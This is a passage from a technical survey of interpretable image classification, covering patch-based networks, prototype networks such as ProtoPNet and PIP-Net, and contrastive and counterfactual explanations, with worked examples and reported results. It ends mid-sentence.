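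Without pooling, the heat maps are finer, but the larger model, HiT-B, drops from 75.0% to 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet. In another small version, the researchers replaced the averaging with a 3 × 3 filter that mixes neighbouring tokens. Even this limited exchange between neighbours raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the patches were no longer separate.

The researchers tested the heat maps by revealing the patches of a blank image from most to least important and averaging the class probability along the way (the insertion score, where higher is better). They also removed patches from the full image in the same order (the deletion score, where lower is better). On photographs of cars, HiT's maps scored 0.66 for insertion and 0.09 for deletion. Grad-CAM scored 0.57 and 0.13 on the same network, and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, scored 0.49 and 0.16.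 When the researchers blurred the hidden patches instead of blanking them, HiT's lead over Grad-CAM on cars shrank for insertion (0.61 against 0.56) but grew for deletion (0.20 against 0.26). On photographs of pets, both had an insertion score of 0.60. HiT's maps also scored better than heat maps for DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer, after the researchers rescaled the curves to make the two networks comparable.

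They also report that the centre of mass of the heat map fell inside the box around the bird in 93.4% of test photographs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a completely uniform map has its centre of mass in the middle of the photograph, where the bird usually is.

### Chest X-rays

A radiologist who disagrees with a program needs to know which part of the X-ray it relied on. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) cut each 512 × 512-pixel X-ray into 64 squares, ran the same convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-S, on each square separately, and averaged the logits. A sigmoid function then turns each finding's average into a probability, independently of the other findings, because a patient can have several at once. In the heat map, red squares are evidence for a finding and blue squares are evidence against it. They trained the model on 223,414 X-rays labelled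 only as whole images.

MedicalPatchNet and an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S had almost equal average AUROCs over ten labels, at 0.907 and 0.908. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a finding scores higher than one without it. Over all 14 labels, the averages were 0.902 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.911 for the ordinary network. The ten labels exclude pneumonia, the only finding for which MedicalPatchNet clearly did worse. Its AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.815 with 64-pixel patches to 0.906 with 256-pixel patches, which suggests that recognizing pneumonia requires a larger area of the image. However, larger patches make the heat map coarser.

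Radiologists had outlined the areas affected by ten findings in a separate set of 668 test images. Wienholt and colleagues checked how often the highest point of each heat map fell inside the outline. The average was 48.5% for the patch logits, 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. A second version, which multiplies the logits by the predicted probability, averaged 47.1%. Wienholt and colleagues report that MedicalPatchNet was best for nine of the ten findings, but this counts the better of its two versions for each finding.

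The plain patch logits, which are the exact contributions, beat Grad-CAM for only four findings. Two of these, lung lesion and pneumothorax (air around the lung), occur in only about 14 and 10 of the test images. Without these two findings, the averages would be 43.7% and 41.8%. It is unclear why the two versions differ so much. Multiplying every patch's score in an image by the same positive number can't move the highest point, so the difference must come from another step, perhaps the smoothing, which averages the maps of slightly shifted copies of the image.

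The results were also mixed for overlap between the whole highlighted area and the outline. MedicalPatchNet scored highest when the average included false alarms and missed findings. When the average included only correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.238 and MedicalPatchNet at most 0.168.

None of these figures measures faithfulness. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures entirely from an "R" marker in the X-ray. A faithful heat map would highlight the marker and miss every fracture, while one that highlighted random bones would sometimes land on a fracture. In one real image that the networks wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, all the heat maps highlighted a chest tube, and MedicalPatchNet's traced it most clearly. Doctors use such tubes to treat pneumothorax, so the tube is a shortcut that a doctor would want to know about.

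Markers usually lie near the edge of the image, where there is little to diagnose. To check whether the network relied on these areas, the researchers averaged the absolute values of each patch's logits over the test images. The influential patches formed a lung-shaped region in the middle, and those at the margins contributed much less. This suggests that the network does not rely on markers in the typical image, but a marker could still have decided the result in a few images without changing the average much. Finding those images requires looking at individual heat maps. A bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast settings of one manufacturer's machines, would be harder to notice because it changes all patches in a similar way.

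### Does evidence add up?

A classifier that sums patch scores can still require several pieces of evidence. If the beak and the wing each add 1 to the score and the label requires 1.5, neither is enough alone. But two beaks would work as well as a beak and a wing. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet stronger evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

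Such a model can't use relations between distant patches as evidence. Wienholt and colleagues mention pulmonary congestion, which often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. Their model, MedicalPatchNet, can add up these signs but can't give them extra weight for occurring together. It still detected enlarged hearts about as well as the ordinary network, even though no single patch shows how wide the heart is. This may be because a larger heart fills more patches, or because its edge looks different.

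The heat map can't distinguish these two explanations because it shows only each patch's score, not what in the patch produced it. Brendel and Bethge noticed the fingers only by looking at many patches with high scores for "tench". Even then, the green background might have mattered more than the fingers. Smaller patches leave fewer possible explanations but also less context.

Averaging can also dilute strong local evidence. Suppose a small bird fills 4 of 49 patches, and the logit for "bird" is 10 in those patches and 0 in the rest, while "lakeside" has a logit of 1 in every patch. The average for "bird" is 0.82, so "lakeside" wins. Karjauv found signs of this on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 labelled 7.2% of them correctly, but the right class scored highest in at least one grid cell for 38.9% of them. Part of this difference arises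 because each image has dozens of cells, and any one of them can be right by chance.

The result also depends on whether a classifier averages the patches' logits or their probabilities. *Look Closer* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, averages probabilities. Suppose one patch has a logit of 12 in favour of "AI-generated" and three have logits of −2. The average logit is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The average of the four probabilities is 0.34, which gives the opposite verdict. Averaging probabilities limits how far a single patch can outweigh the others. Wienholt and colleagues averaged logits to avoid this limit.

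The exact values of the patch logits may matter less than they appear to. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With the best thresholds, this lowered top-5 accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so counting the patches that favoured each class was nearly enough to classify the image.

### The cost in accuracy

The loss from keeping patches separate varies greatly with the task, as the results from 2025 show.

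| Model with separate patches | Task and measure | Its result | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-B | ImageNet, accuracy | 75.0% | 81.1% (DeiT-B), 83.6% (DeiT3-B) |
| HiT-S | ImageNet, accuracy | 71.4% | 79.8% (DeiT-S), 81.4% (DeiT3-S) |
| HiT-B | 200 bird species, accuracy | 79.0% | 84.9% (both) |
| MedicalPatchNet | 14 chest X-ray labels, AUROC | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| MedicalPatchNet | everyday photographs, AUROC | 0.959 | 0.974 |

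DeiT3 is the fairer comparison for HiT because Jeanneret and colleagues trained HiT with a similar procedure. The gap might shrink with more training. Doubling the training time improved HiT-S by about two points, and the researchers believe it was still improving. In Karjauv's 2026 tests, the best ordinary classifier reached 84.7%, almost ten points above HiT-B.

The AUROC understates how much worse MedicalPatchNet did than the ordinary network on everyday photographs. At the thresholds the researchers used, MedicalPatchNet detected 64.0% of the objects present, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Chest X-rays may be unusually well suited to scoring each patch separately, because they all show the same part of the body and many findings have a distinctive local appearance.

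Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, tried to avoid the loss by letting patch tokens exchange information as usual and splitting only the final score. Their medical image classifier computes a weighted average of the last layer's patch tokens, so each token's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly. But as in Karjauv's networks, a token may contain information from anywhere in the image, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to estimate which input patches that information came from. They describe its output as approximate.

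This estimate is supposed to capture what a token received from other patches, but part of the training pulls it towards the token's own patch. The program also selects the tokens to trace by their weights in the average, which are the same for every class, so the map can't show that one patch supports pneumonia and another supports a different diagnosis. The exact contributions in the last layer could show this.

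## Explaining a patch by its match to training patches

A BagNet gives each patch a score but doesn't explain why the patch counts as evidence for the class. A birdwatcher might explain it by saying that this shoulder looks like the shoulders of other red-winged blackbirds. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a network that classifies images through such comparisons, called ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"). It explains a prediction by showing patches of the new photograph next to the training patches they match.

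### From distances to class scores

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a 224 × 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 feature map. Each of the 49 locations has a vector z_i of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype p_j is a stored vector of the same length, and each class has ten of them. For every prototype and location, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z_i − p_j‖² and converts it into a similarity:

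sim(z_i, p_j) = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is about 9.2 for identical vectors and 0.69 when d² = 1, and it approaches 0 as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity at any location. The logit for class c is a weighted sum of these maxima:

s_c = Σ_j w_cj × max_i sim(z_i, p_j)

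Suppose a ProtoPNet has only two prototypes, one from the shoulder of a red-winged blackbird and one from the head of a rusty blackbird. The table shows three locations in a new photograph, and the other 46 are further from both prototypes.

| Location | d² to shoulder prototype | Similarity | d² to head prototype | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoulder | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| head | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
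| cattail | 2.00 | 0.41 | 3.00 | 0.29 |

The maxima are 3.93 and 1.61. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The logit for "red-winged blackbird" is then 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 3.12, and the logit for "rusty blackbird" is 1.61 − 0.5 × 3.93 = −0.35. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, and at zero the logits would be 3.93 and 1.61. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype wing.

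Because of the maximum, each prototype counts only once per photograph. Five wheels match a wheel prototype only as well as the best of them does alone, whereas in a BagNet each wheel adds to the score. For the same reason, a patch's contribution isn't the amount the score would fall without that patch. If someone masked the shoulder in the example and the other vectors stayed the same, the head would become the best match for the shoulder prototype, and the score would fall by 3.93 − 0.69 = 3.24.

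### Tying each prototype to a photograph

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss penalizes wrong labels, and it is lower when every training photograph has at least one location close to a prototype of its own class and all its locations are far from the prototypes of other classes. Doersch and colleagues required roughly the same two things of patches of Paris, but here they are used to train the classifier.

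At this point, a prototype is just a list of numbers that need not correspond to any photograph. The next step, called projection, replaces it with the nearest vector from any training photograph of its class:

p_j ← the z closest to p_j, among all locations in training images of that class

Training adjusts the weights w_cj only after this step, while everything else stays fixed. To display a prototype, the program enlarges its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the training photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. It marks the matching patch in a new photograph the same way.

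Moving the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the top logit exceeds the second by enough. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must be at least 2 × 10 × log 2 ≈ 13.9, which makes the top class about a million times as probable as the next. ProtoPNet's logits can be large (the woodpecker's head alone had a similarity of 6.5), so some photographs may meet this condition, but the proof doesn't cover less confident predictions.

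The accuracy of the finished network is more reassuring. In the 2018 results on photographs cropped to the bird, a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-34 reached 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary ResNet-34. With VGG-19, ProtoPNet was ahead, at 78.0% against 75.1%. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8%, but checking the combined model would mean looking at about 6,000 prototypes.

### Fewer prototypes

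A single ProtoPNet compares each bird with 2,000 prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) reduced this to about 200 with ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. A photograph goes right with probability exp(−d), where d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest location in the photograph, and otherwise goes left. Suppose the first prototype is a red chest, at a distance of 0.1, and the second is a black eye stripe, at a distance of 2. The path "red chest, no eye stripe" then has probability 0.905 × (1 − 0.135) = 0.78. Each path ends in a leaf that stores a probability for every species. The prediction is the average of these probabilities across all leaves, weighted by the probability of each leaf's path.

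Nauta and colleagues report that replacing these probabilities with yes-or-no decisions does not reduce accuracy. A reader then follows a single path of about eight decisions. For example, the tree classifies a bird as a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. ProtoPNet mostly does not use such negative evidence, and a box drawn on the tanager could not show that a stripe is missing.

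The basic design has changed little since then. *Beyond L₂* (2026) still defines these networks by a maximum similarity per prototype and a weighted sum. Zhu, Fan and colleagues observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) that the prototypes usually focus on redundant concepts. If ten prototypes show the same wing, the explanation takes longer to read but doesn't tell the reader much more than one prototype would.

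### When a match doesn't look like one

All these networks assume that patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption for ProtoPNet. It also tested the converse, whether ProtoPNet matches patches that look alike to people.

For the first test, the researchers took a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head of the bird. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels to lower the prototype's similarity to the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. People couldn't see the change, and the network still named the right species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach. The researchers tried this on 200 photographs with the five best-matching prototypes of each. They moved the match for at least one prototype in 99.5%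 of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise. The noise has to be computed for a particular network, so the test shows that a close match can be meaningless, but not that this is common in ordinary photographs. Training the network on noisy images reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0% but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

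Their second test is closer to everyday conditions. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species alone, a difference that could easily arise when photographs come from different sources. People can barely see the compression, but the ResNet-18 version's accuracy fell from 80.2% on test photographs compressed the same way to 44.8% on the originals. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed species. If the two halves are about equal in size, accuracy on the compressed species fell by around 71 points.

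When the researchers removed the compression from a photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The network had evidently learned to use the traces of compression, but this was not visible in its explanations, which showed a patch of one bird next to a similar-looking patch of another. A reader would have assumed the match was based on the birds' plumage or shape.

This problem is easier to fix than the first. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks with each image compressed half of the time, regardless of species. ResNet-18 then reached 74.7% on the partly compressed photographs and 76.3% on the originals, and the similarities varied less. But this fix requires knowing about the compression, which the explanations don't reveal.

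Another reply is to find out what a match is based on. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations to ProtoPNet's learned prototypes. A program can change the colours or shapes in a photograph and record how each similarity score changes. If changing the hue of the red shoulder eliminates the match, colour was important to it. The test covers only the properties that somebody thought to vary.

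Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, suspect that the way earlier networks learn their prototypes causes much of the mismatch. Those networks encourage images of the same class to share prototypes, even if the images have nothing visible in common. Suppose each drawing in a set shows two children, who are happy whenever the drawing also contains a sun or a dog. A network that classifies the drawings as "happy" or "sad" could learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs. It would classify every drawing correctly, even though a sun and a dog look nothing alike to a person.

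PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. The program makes two altered copies of each image, with changes chosen so that people would still consider the copies similar. At each location, a softmax divides a total of 1 among the prototypes. Training then minimizes

−log(z′ · z″)

averaged over locations, where z′ and z″ hold the prototype shares for the same patch in the two copies. With two prototypes, the loss is 0 if both copies have shares of (1, 0). It is 0.69 if both have (0.5, 0.5), and 1.71 if one has (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The network therefore has to assign each patch clearly to one prototype, and to the same one in both copies. A second term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, since the network could otherwise assign every patch to the same prototype.

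Class scores are again weighted sums of the maxima, but no weight can be negative. If a photograph contains none of PIP-Net's prototypes, all the scores stay near zero, and PIP-Net can leave the photograph unclassified. Nauta and colleagues found that the prototypes correlate with object parts that people had labelled. If the altered copies included compressed ones, this training should also reduce the effect of compressing a bird photograph.

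A prototype in PIP-Net is a whole feature map instead of a stored vector, and readers judge it by the training patches that activate it most. Seeing several patches can reveal that a prototype combines different concepts, which ProtoPNet's single training patch would hide. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows ten patches per prototype, finds that some PIP-Net prototypes do combine several concepts, and proposes a method for splitting them, YoursProtoP. Checking every prototype by eye can take a while, though. The PIP-Net version in Wienholt and colleagues' 2025 work on chest X-rays has 768 prototypes.

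LucidPPN, another successor, separates colour from shape, which would help a reader who wants to know why two patches matched. Tan et al. (2026), in *OPAL*, object that LucidPPN depends on a separate model to discover the parts. They also argue that PIP-Net's prototypes represent abstract concepts and make it hard to tell which regions the model uses. They say their own network, OPAL, needs only one stage of training and is interpretable by design. But simpler training doesn't by itself make patches with similar vectors look similar to people, so OPAL needs the same tests as ProtoPNet.

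### When the box is in the wrong place

Even if the two patches look alike, the network may not have compared them. ProtoPNet's display is based on the assumption that a vector in the top left corner of the feature map describes the top left corner of the photograph. But a location's receptive field may cover the entire image. Suppose the vector at a branch's location matches a prototype because it contains information about the bird beside the branch. The program would draw its box around the branch, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the network used the branch to recognize the bird.

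Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested how often such errors occur. For each match, they took the location with the highest similarity and traced that similarity back to the pixels. Their best method was Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which passes the similarity backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. They then blacked out up to 2% of the image, starting with the most important pixels, and measured the average share of the similarity that remained. The table gives the results for patches in test photographs of birds, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network. Lower values mean the method found pixels that mattered more.

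| Model | Original display | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (photographs cropped to the bird) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree (full photographs) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoTree's own display did little better than random pixels. ProtoPNet's did much better, probably because any patch of a cropped photograph is likely to fall on the bird.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also checked how many of the displayed patches showed the bird. With ProtoTree's original display, 51.9% of the patches in test photographs were almost entirely background, meaning that less than 5% of their area overlapped with the bird. With PRP, only 0.5% were. The original display had made the network look biased toward the background, when it had mostly used the birds. With a third method, SmoothGrads, the figure was 14.5%, so the exact amount depends on how the similarity is traced. PRP did better than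 SmoothGrads in the blackout test for ProtoTree, which is a reason to trust its figure more.

A badly placed box can also make a biased network look sound. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the same paper, cites evidence that ProtoPNet's display can hide a network's reliance on features such as watermarks. Four other successors of ProtoPNet share its code and may have the same problem.

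In the blackout test, PRP improved the display without any change to the network, which gives some support to the view that only the display needs replacing. But readers would then depend on a second method to interpret the first, and prototypes were supposed to make that unnecessary. A small box also would not always be enough. For ProtoTree, the researchers had to black out about 7% of the image before a prototype lost 80% of its similarity. That is the area of a square 59 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph, while one cell of the 7 × 7 grid is only 32 pixels wide.

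Keeping each patch's features local, as BagNets and HiT do, would address the cause, but transformer versions of ProtoPNet have made the features less local. ProtoPFormer compares prototypes with both the class token and the patch tokens of a vision transformer, and Jeanneret and colleagues point out that its patch tokens don't contain purely local information. A prototype that matches the class token doesn't correspond to any particular place in the photograph.

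### Matching patches with retrieved photographs

A classifier can also compare a new photograph directly with training photographs instead of stored prototypes. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) starts from a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier. This classifier represents each photograph by the average of its ResNet-50 feature map and chooses the most common label among the 20 most similar training photographs. It classified an ibex in front of a cloudy blue sky as a parachute, because most photographs of parachutes contain a similar sky.

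The two new classifiers put more weight on details by re-ranking the 50 nearest photographs based on patch comparisons, then letting the new top 20 vote. Suppose the original top 20 for a photograph of an ibex contained 12 parachutes and 8 ibexes. If the animal's horns and legs match those of the other ibexes well, the new top 20 might contain 14 ibexes and 6 parachutes, which changes the label from parachute to ibex.

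Both classifiers divide each photograph into 49 patches and base the new ranking on five pairs of patches, but they choose these pairs differently:

- EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance. It gives every patch a weight for its importance and computes the cheapest way to move the weights of one photograph onto the patches of the other, where moving weight between dissimilar patches costs more. It keeps the five pairs between which the most weight moves.
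- CHM-Corr first uses another network, CHM, to find a counterpart for each of the 49 patches. It keeps the patches that a heat map marks as important, and adds up the similarities of the five best-matching pairs.

The explanation shows five training photographs from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. These patch matches determine the new ranking, but the shortlist of 50 comes from whole-image features. If the sky had kept every ibex off the shortlist, comparing patches could not have brought one back. The patch vectors also come from a deep network with large receptive fields, so the boxes have the same weakness as ProtoPNet's.

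On ImageNet, ResNet-50 was right for 76.1% of the images, EMD-Corr for 74.9% and CHM-Corr for 74.4%. The comparisons were more useful for unusual images. Nguyen and colleagues digitally added a patch to ImageNet photographs that was designed to make ResNet-50 label them "toaster". ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 55.0%, while CHM-Corr reached 59.9%. Most of this advantage came from using neighbours, since plain kNN reached 59.3%. For artworks and other renditions, ResNet-50 and kNN both reached 36.2% and EMD-Corr reached 37.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the patches.

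The researchers also replaced the automatically chosen patches with five body parts that bird guides use, such as the beak and the tail. Accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 83.3% to 81.5%. They take this as evidence that the automatic patches matter more than the expert ones. The automatic patches can include background, though, so some of the difference may come from habitat.

### Do the matches help people judge a label?

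Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanations on 709 people, about 60 for each method and data set. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and confidence, a few example photographs of the class and, in most groups, an explanation. They then decided whether the label was right. Only people who made no mistakes on a short test went on to the main study, which had 30 images. For each method, the researchers selected 300 images with correct labels and 300 with wrong ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Some groups saw the same kind of neighbours without boxes, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of the boxes.

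| What participants saw | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50's label, no explanation | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| kNN neighbours | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours without boxes | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours with boxes | 67.6% | 78.9% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours without boxes | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes | 69.7% | 77.2% |

For birds, the boxes raised accuracy by about four points, a statistically significant difference. For ImageNet, they made no significant difference, and the people with no explanation did best. Most people already know what a toaster looks like, so they may have little to gain from comparing its parts. The groups for different classifiers saw different images and mistakes, which makes their results harder to compare.

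The benefit for birds came entirely from catching mistakes. People shown CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without an explanation and 33.2% for those shown kNN neighbours. But people shown the boxes also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 86.0% compared with 89.9% for people without an explanation.

Half of the labels in the study were wrong, so people's accuracy depended heavily on catching mistakes. If the same people checked a classifier that is right 85% of the time, which is close to what these classifiers achieve on birds, and accepted correct and wrong labels at the same rates as before, those with CHM-Corr's boxes would be right in 81.1% of cases and those without an explanation in 82.6%. The boxes would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 24% of the labels were wrong. Someone who accepted every label would be right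 in 85% of cases, more often than either group.

It therefore makes more sense to ask people only about the doubtful cases. Nguyen and colleagues calculated what the accuracy would be if the classifier decided whenever it was confident and people decided the rest. On ImageNet, this raised CHM-Corr's accuracy from 85.4% to 87.9%. ResNet-50's accuracy rose just as much, from 86.1% to 88.6%, even though people saw no explanation of its predictions. On birds, CHM-Corr improved from 85.5% to 86.3%, but the average change across the four classifiers was almost zero.

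All five neighbours in these explanations come from the predicted class, so a participant who doubts the label can't see how well the bird matches any other species. *PCNN* (2023) addresses this by showing one neighbour from each of several top-ranked classes. Its human study compares this display with the older one, again using 300 correctly and 300 wrongly classified birds.

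## Patches that explain why one class was predicted rather than another

PCNN's display shows neighbours from several species, which lets a reader compare the candidates but doesn't show which patch led the classifier to choose one over the others. The patch that adds most to the predicted class's score may add nearly as much to the score of the next most likely class. A wing, for example, is evidence for every bird species the classifier can predict.

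### Evidence for a difference

A patch is contrastive evidence for class a over class b if it raises the difference between their scores, s_a − s_b. For logits, this difference has a simple meaning, because the softmax gives

p_a / p_b = exp(s_a − s_b)

Suppose a classifier adds up separate contributions from three patches, much as a BagNet does.

| Patch | Red-winged blackbird | Rusty blackbird | Cardinal | Red-winged minus rusty | Red-winged minus cardinal |
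|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black plumage | 3.0 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| red shoulder | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| cattail | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| total | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The plumage adds most to the prediction "red-winged blackbird", but it hardly helps to rule out the rusty blackbird. With all three patches, "red-winged blackbird" is about 30 times as probable as "rusty blackbird". Removing the plumage lowers this ratio only to about 25, while removing the shoulder lowers it to about 2.5. For ruling out the cardinal, the plumage matters most and the shoulder least.

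*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) calls explanations of a single class pointwise and explanations of a choice between two classes contrastive. The two kinds of explanation can differ considerably in real networks. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) measured contrasts in a ResNet-50 using concepts instead of patches. A concept here is a pattern that recurs in the network's internal activations. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several concepts that mattered for "beagle" raised the logits for both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled out, and one concept favoured the foxhound. The same concepts distinguished beagles more clearly from Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

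### Heat maps of a difference

Ordinary heat maps often look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made heat maps for the two most probable classes of each photograph and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks and report that most failed. Their own method, CASE, takes the gradient of the class score and removes the component it shares with classes that the network often confuses with the predicted one.

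The maps for two classes can overlap heavily and still be correct. If a network bases both scores on the same blue feathers, identical maps describe it accurately, but they can't show why it predicted one class rather than the other.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give this explanation for photographs of the blue grosbeak. Grad-CAM highlights its blue body, which also raises the score for the grandala, another blue bird. The two differ mainly in their wings. Grad-CAM computes its map as

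L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

where A_k is the grid formed by the kth number at every location of the feature map, α_k is the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Finer-CAM replaces α_k with

α_k(a) − γ × α_k(b)

where b is the rival class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. This needs no photograph of the rival, and it moves the highlight to the grosbeak's wings.

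By default, γ is 0.6, so the map subtracts only 60% of a patch's effect on the rival class's score. In the blackbird example, the plumage would get 3.0 − 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.32 and the shoulder 2.3. The shoulder now comes first, but the plumage is still fairly bright. A patch can also be bright when it is evidence against both classes. For example, a patch that lowers the predicted class's score by 1 and the rival's by 3 gets −1 + 0.6 × 3 = 0.8.

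To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. On photographs of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM, which by default combines comparisons with three similar classes. The ordinary deletion score was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.079 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Finer-CAM. They argue, fairly, that the deletion score ignores the similar class. But the relative drop measures almost exactly what Finer-CAM is designed to find, so the improvement is modest evidence for the method.

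The relative drop also depended on the rival class. It was 0.198 when the comparison used only the second-ranked class and 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM, when it used only the fourth-ranked class.

### Swapping cells between two photographs

A heat map of a difference doesn't show what the network would have needed to see instead. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal and colleagues answer this with a second photograph, which the network assigns to the rival class. Their program copies cells from the rival's feature map into the first photograph's feature map and looks for the fewest swaps that change the label. If f(I) and f(I′) are the two feature maps, the altered one is

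f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a holds a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every other cell, ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in a, and P rearranges the rival's cells so that any of them can go in any position. The aim is to find the a with the fewest 1s for which the network predicts the rival class.

With a 7 × 7 grid, there are 2,401 ways to swap one cell and about 2.8 million ways to swap two, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The program therefore searches greedily. It tries every single swap, keeps the one that most increases the rival's probability, and repeats this with the remaining cells until the label changes. This may take more swaps than necessary, for example if the network predicts the rival only when both its beak and its wing are present.

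A faster version replaces the zeros and ones in a and P with fractions that add up to 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them. A penalty pushes each choice towards a single cell. On bird images, this version found the same swap as the exhaustive search in about 80% of cases.

Goyal and colleagues used VGG-16 to classify 200 bird species. Changing the label to a similar species took 5.3 swaps on average, and changing it to a random species took 7.4. In one photograph, the network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red on its wing was hard to see. When they asked what would have produced the right label, the program copied in a red spot from another photograph.

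The method can also show that something was missing. To turn one handwritten digit into a 4, the program replaced empty background with a pen stroke. But every swap removes one cell and adds another, so a new label doesn't show whether the removal or the addition mattered more. Replacing the same cell with zeros would help to separate the two effects.

### Learning birds from the swaps

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the swaps could teach people to tell birds apart. Twenty-six graduate students of machine learning completed an average of 6.2 sessions each. Each session covered two species, with 9 training photographs and 5 test photographs. A student who chose the wrong species during training received one of three kinds of feedback.

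| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% |
| a Grad-CAM heat map | 74.29% |
| the regions to swap | 78.77% |

The difference between the first and last rows is about 0.4 of a question per session. It was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM was significant only at 51%. The researchers acknowledge that this needs further study. Nine people who knew nothing about machine learning improved more, from 61.7% without explanations to 72.4% with the swaps, but this is a very small group. The swap feedback also used a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, and that comparison may have helped by itself.

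Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether explanations help people predict when a classifier will be right. They divided 180 people into nine groups, one of which saw no explanations. They report that the group with swaps did significantly better than the groups with heat maps, which did no better than the group without explanations. They give no figures for this comparison in their short account. The title is misleading because they use "attention" for heat maps such as those from Grad-CAM and LIME, and none of their methods displays a network's attention weights.

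### Requiring the parts to match

Some swaps make little sense to a person. In one example from Goyal and colleagues, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) reran the method in *Making Heads or Tails* and found that only 8.3% of its swaps involved the same labelled part in both birds.

To encourage matching parts, they added a second network, which had learned from photographs without labels. It gives each cell a vector u, and the probability that cell i of the first photograph matches cell j of the rival's is

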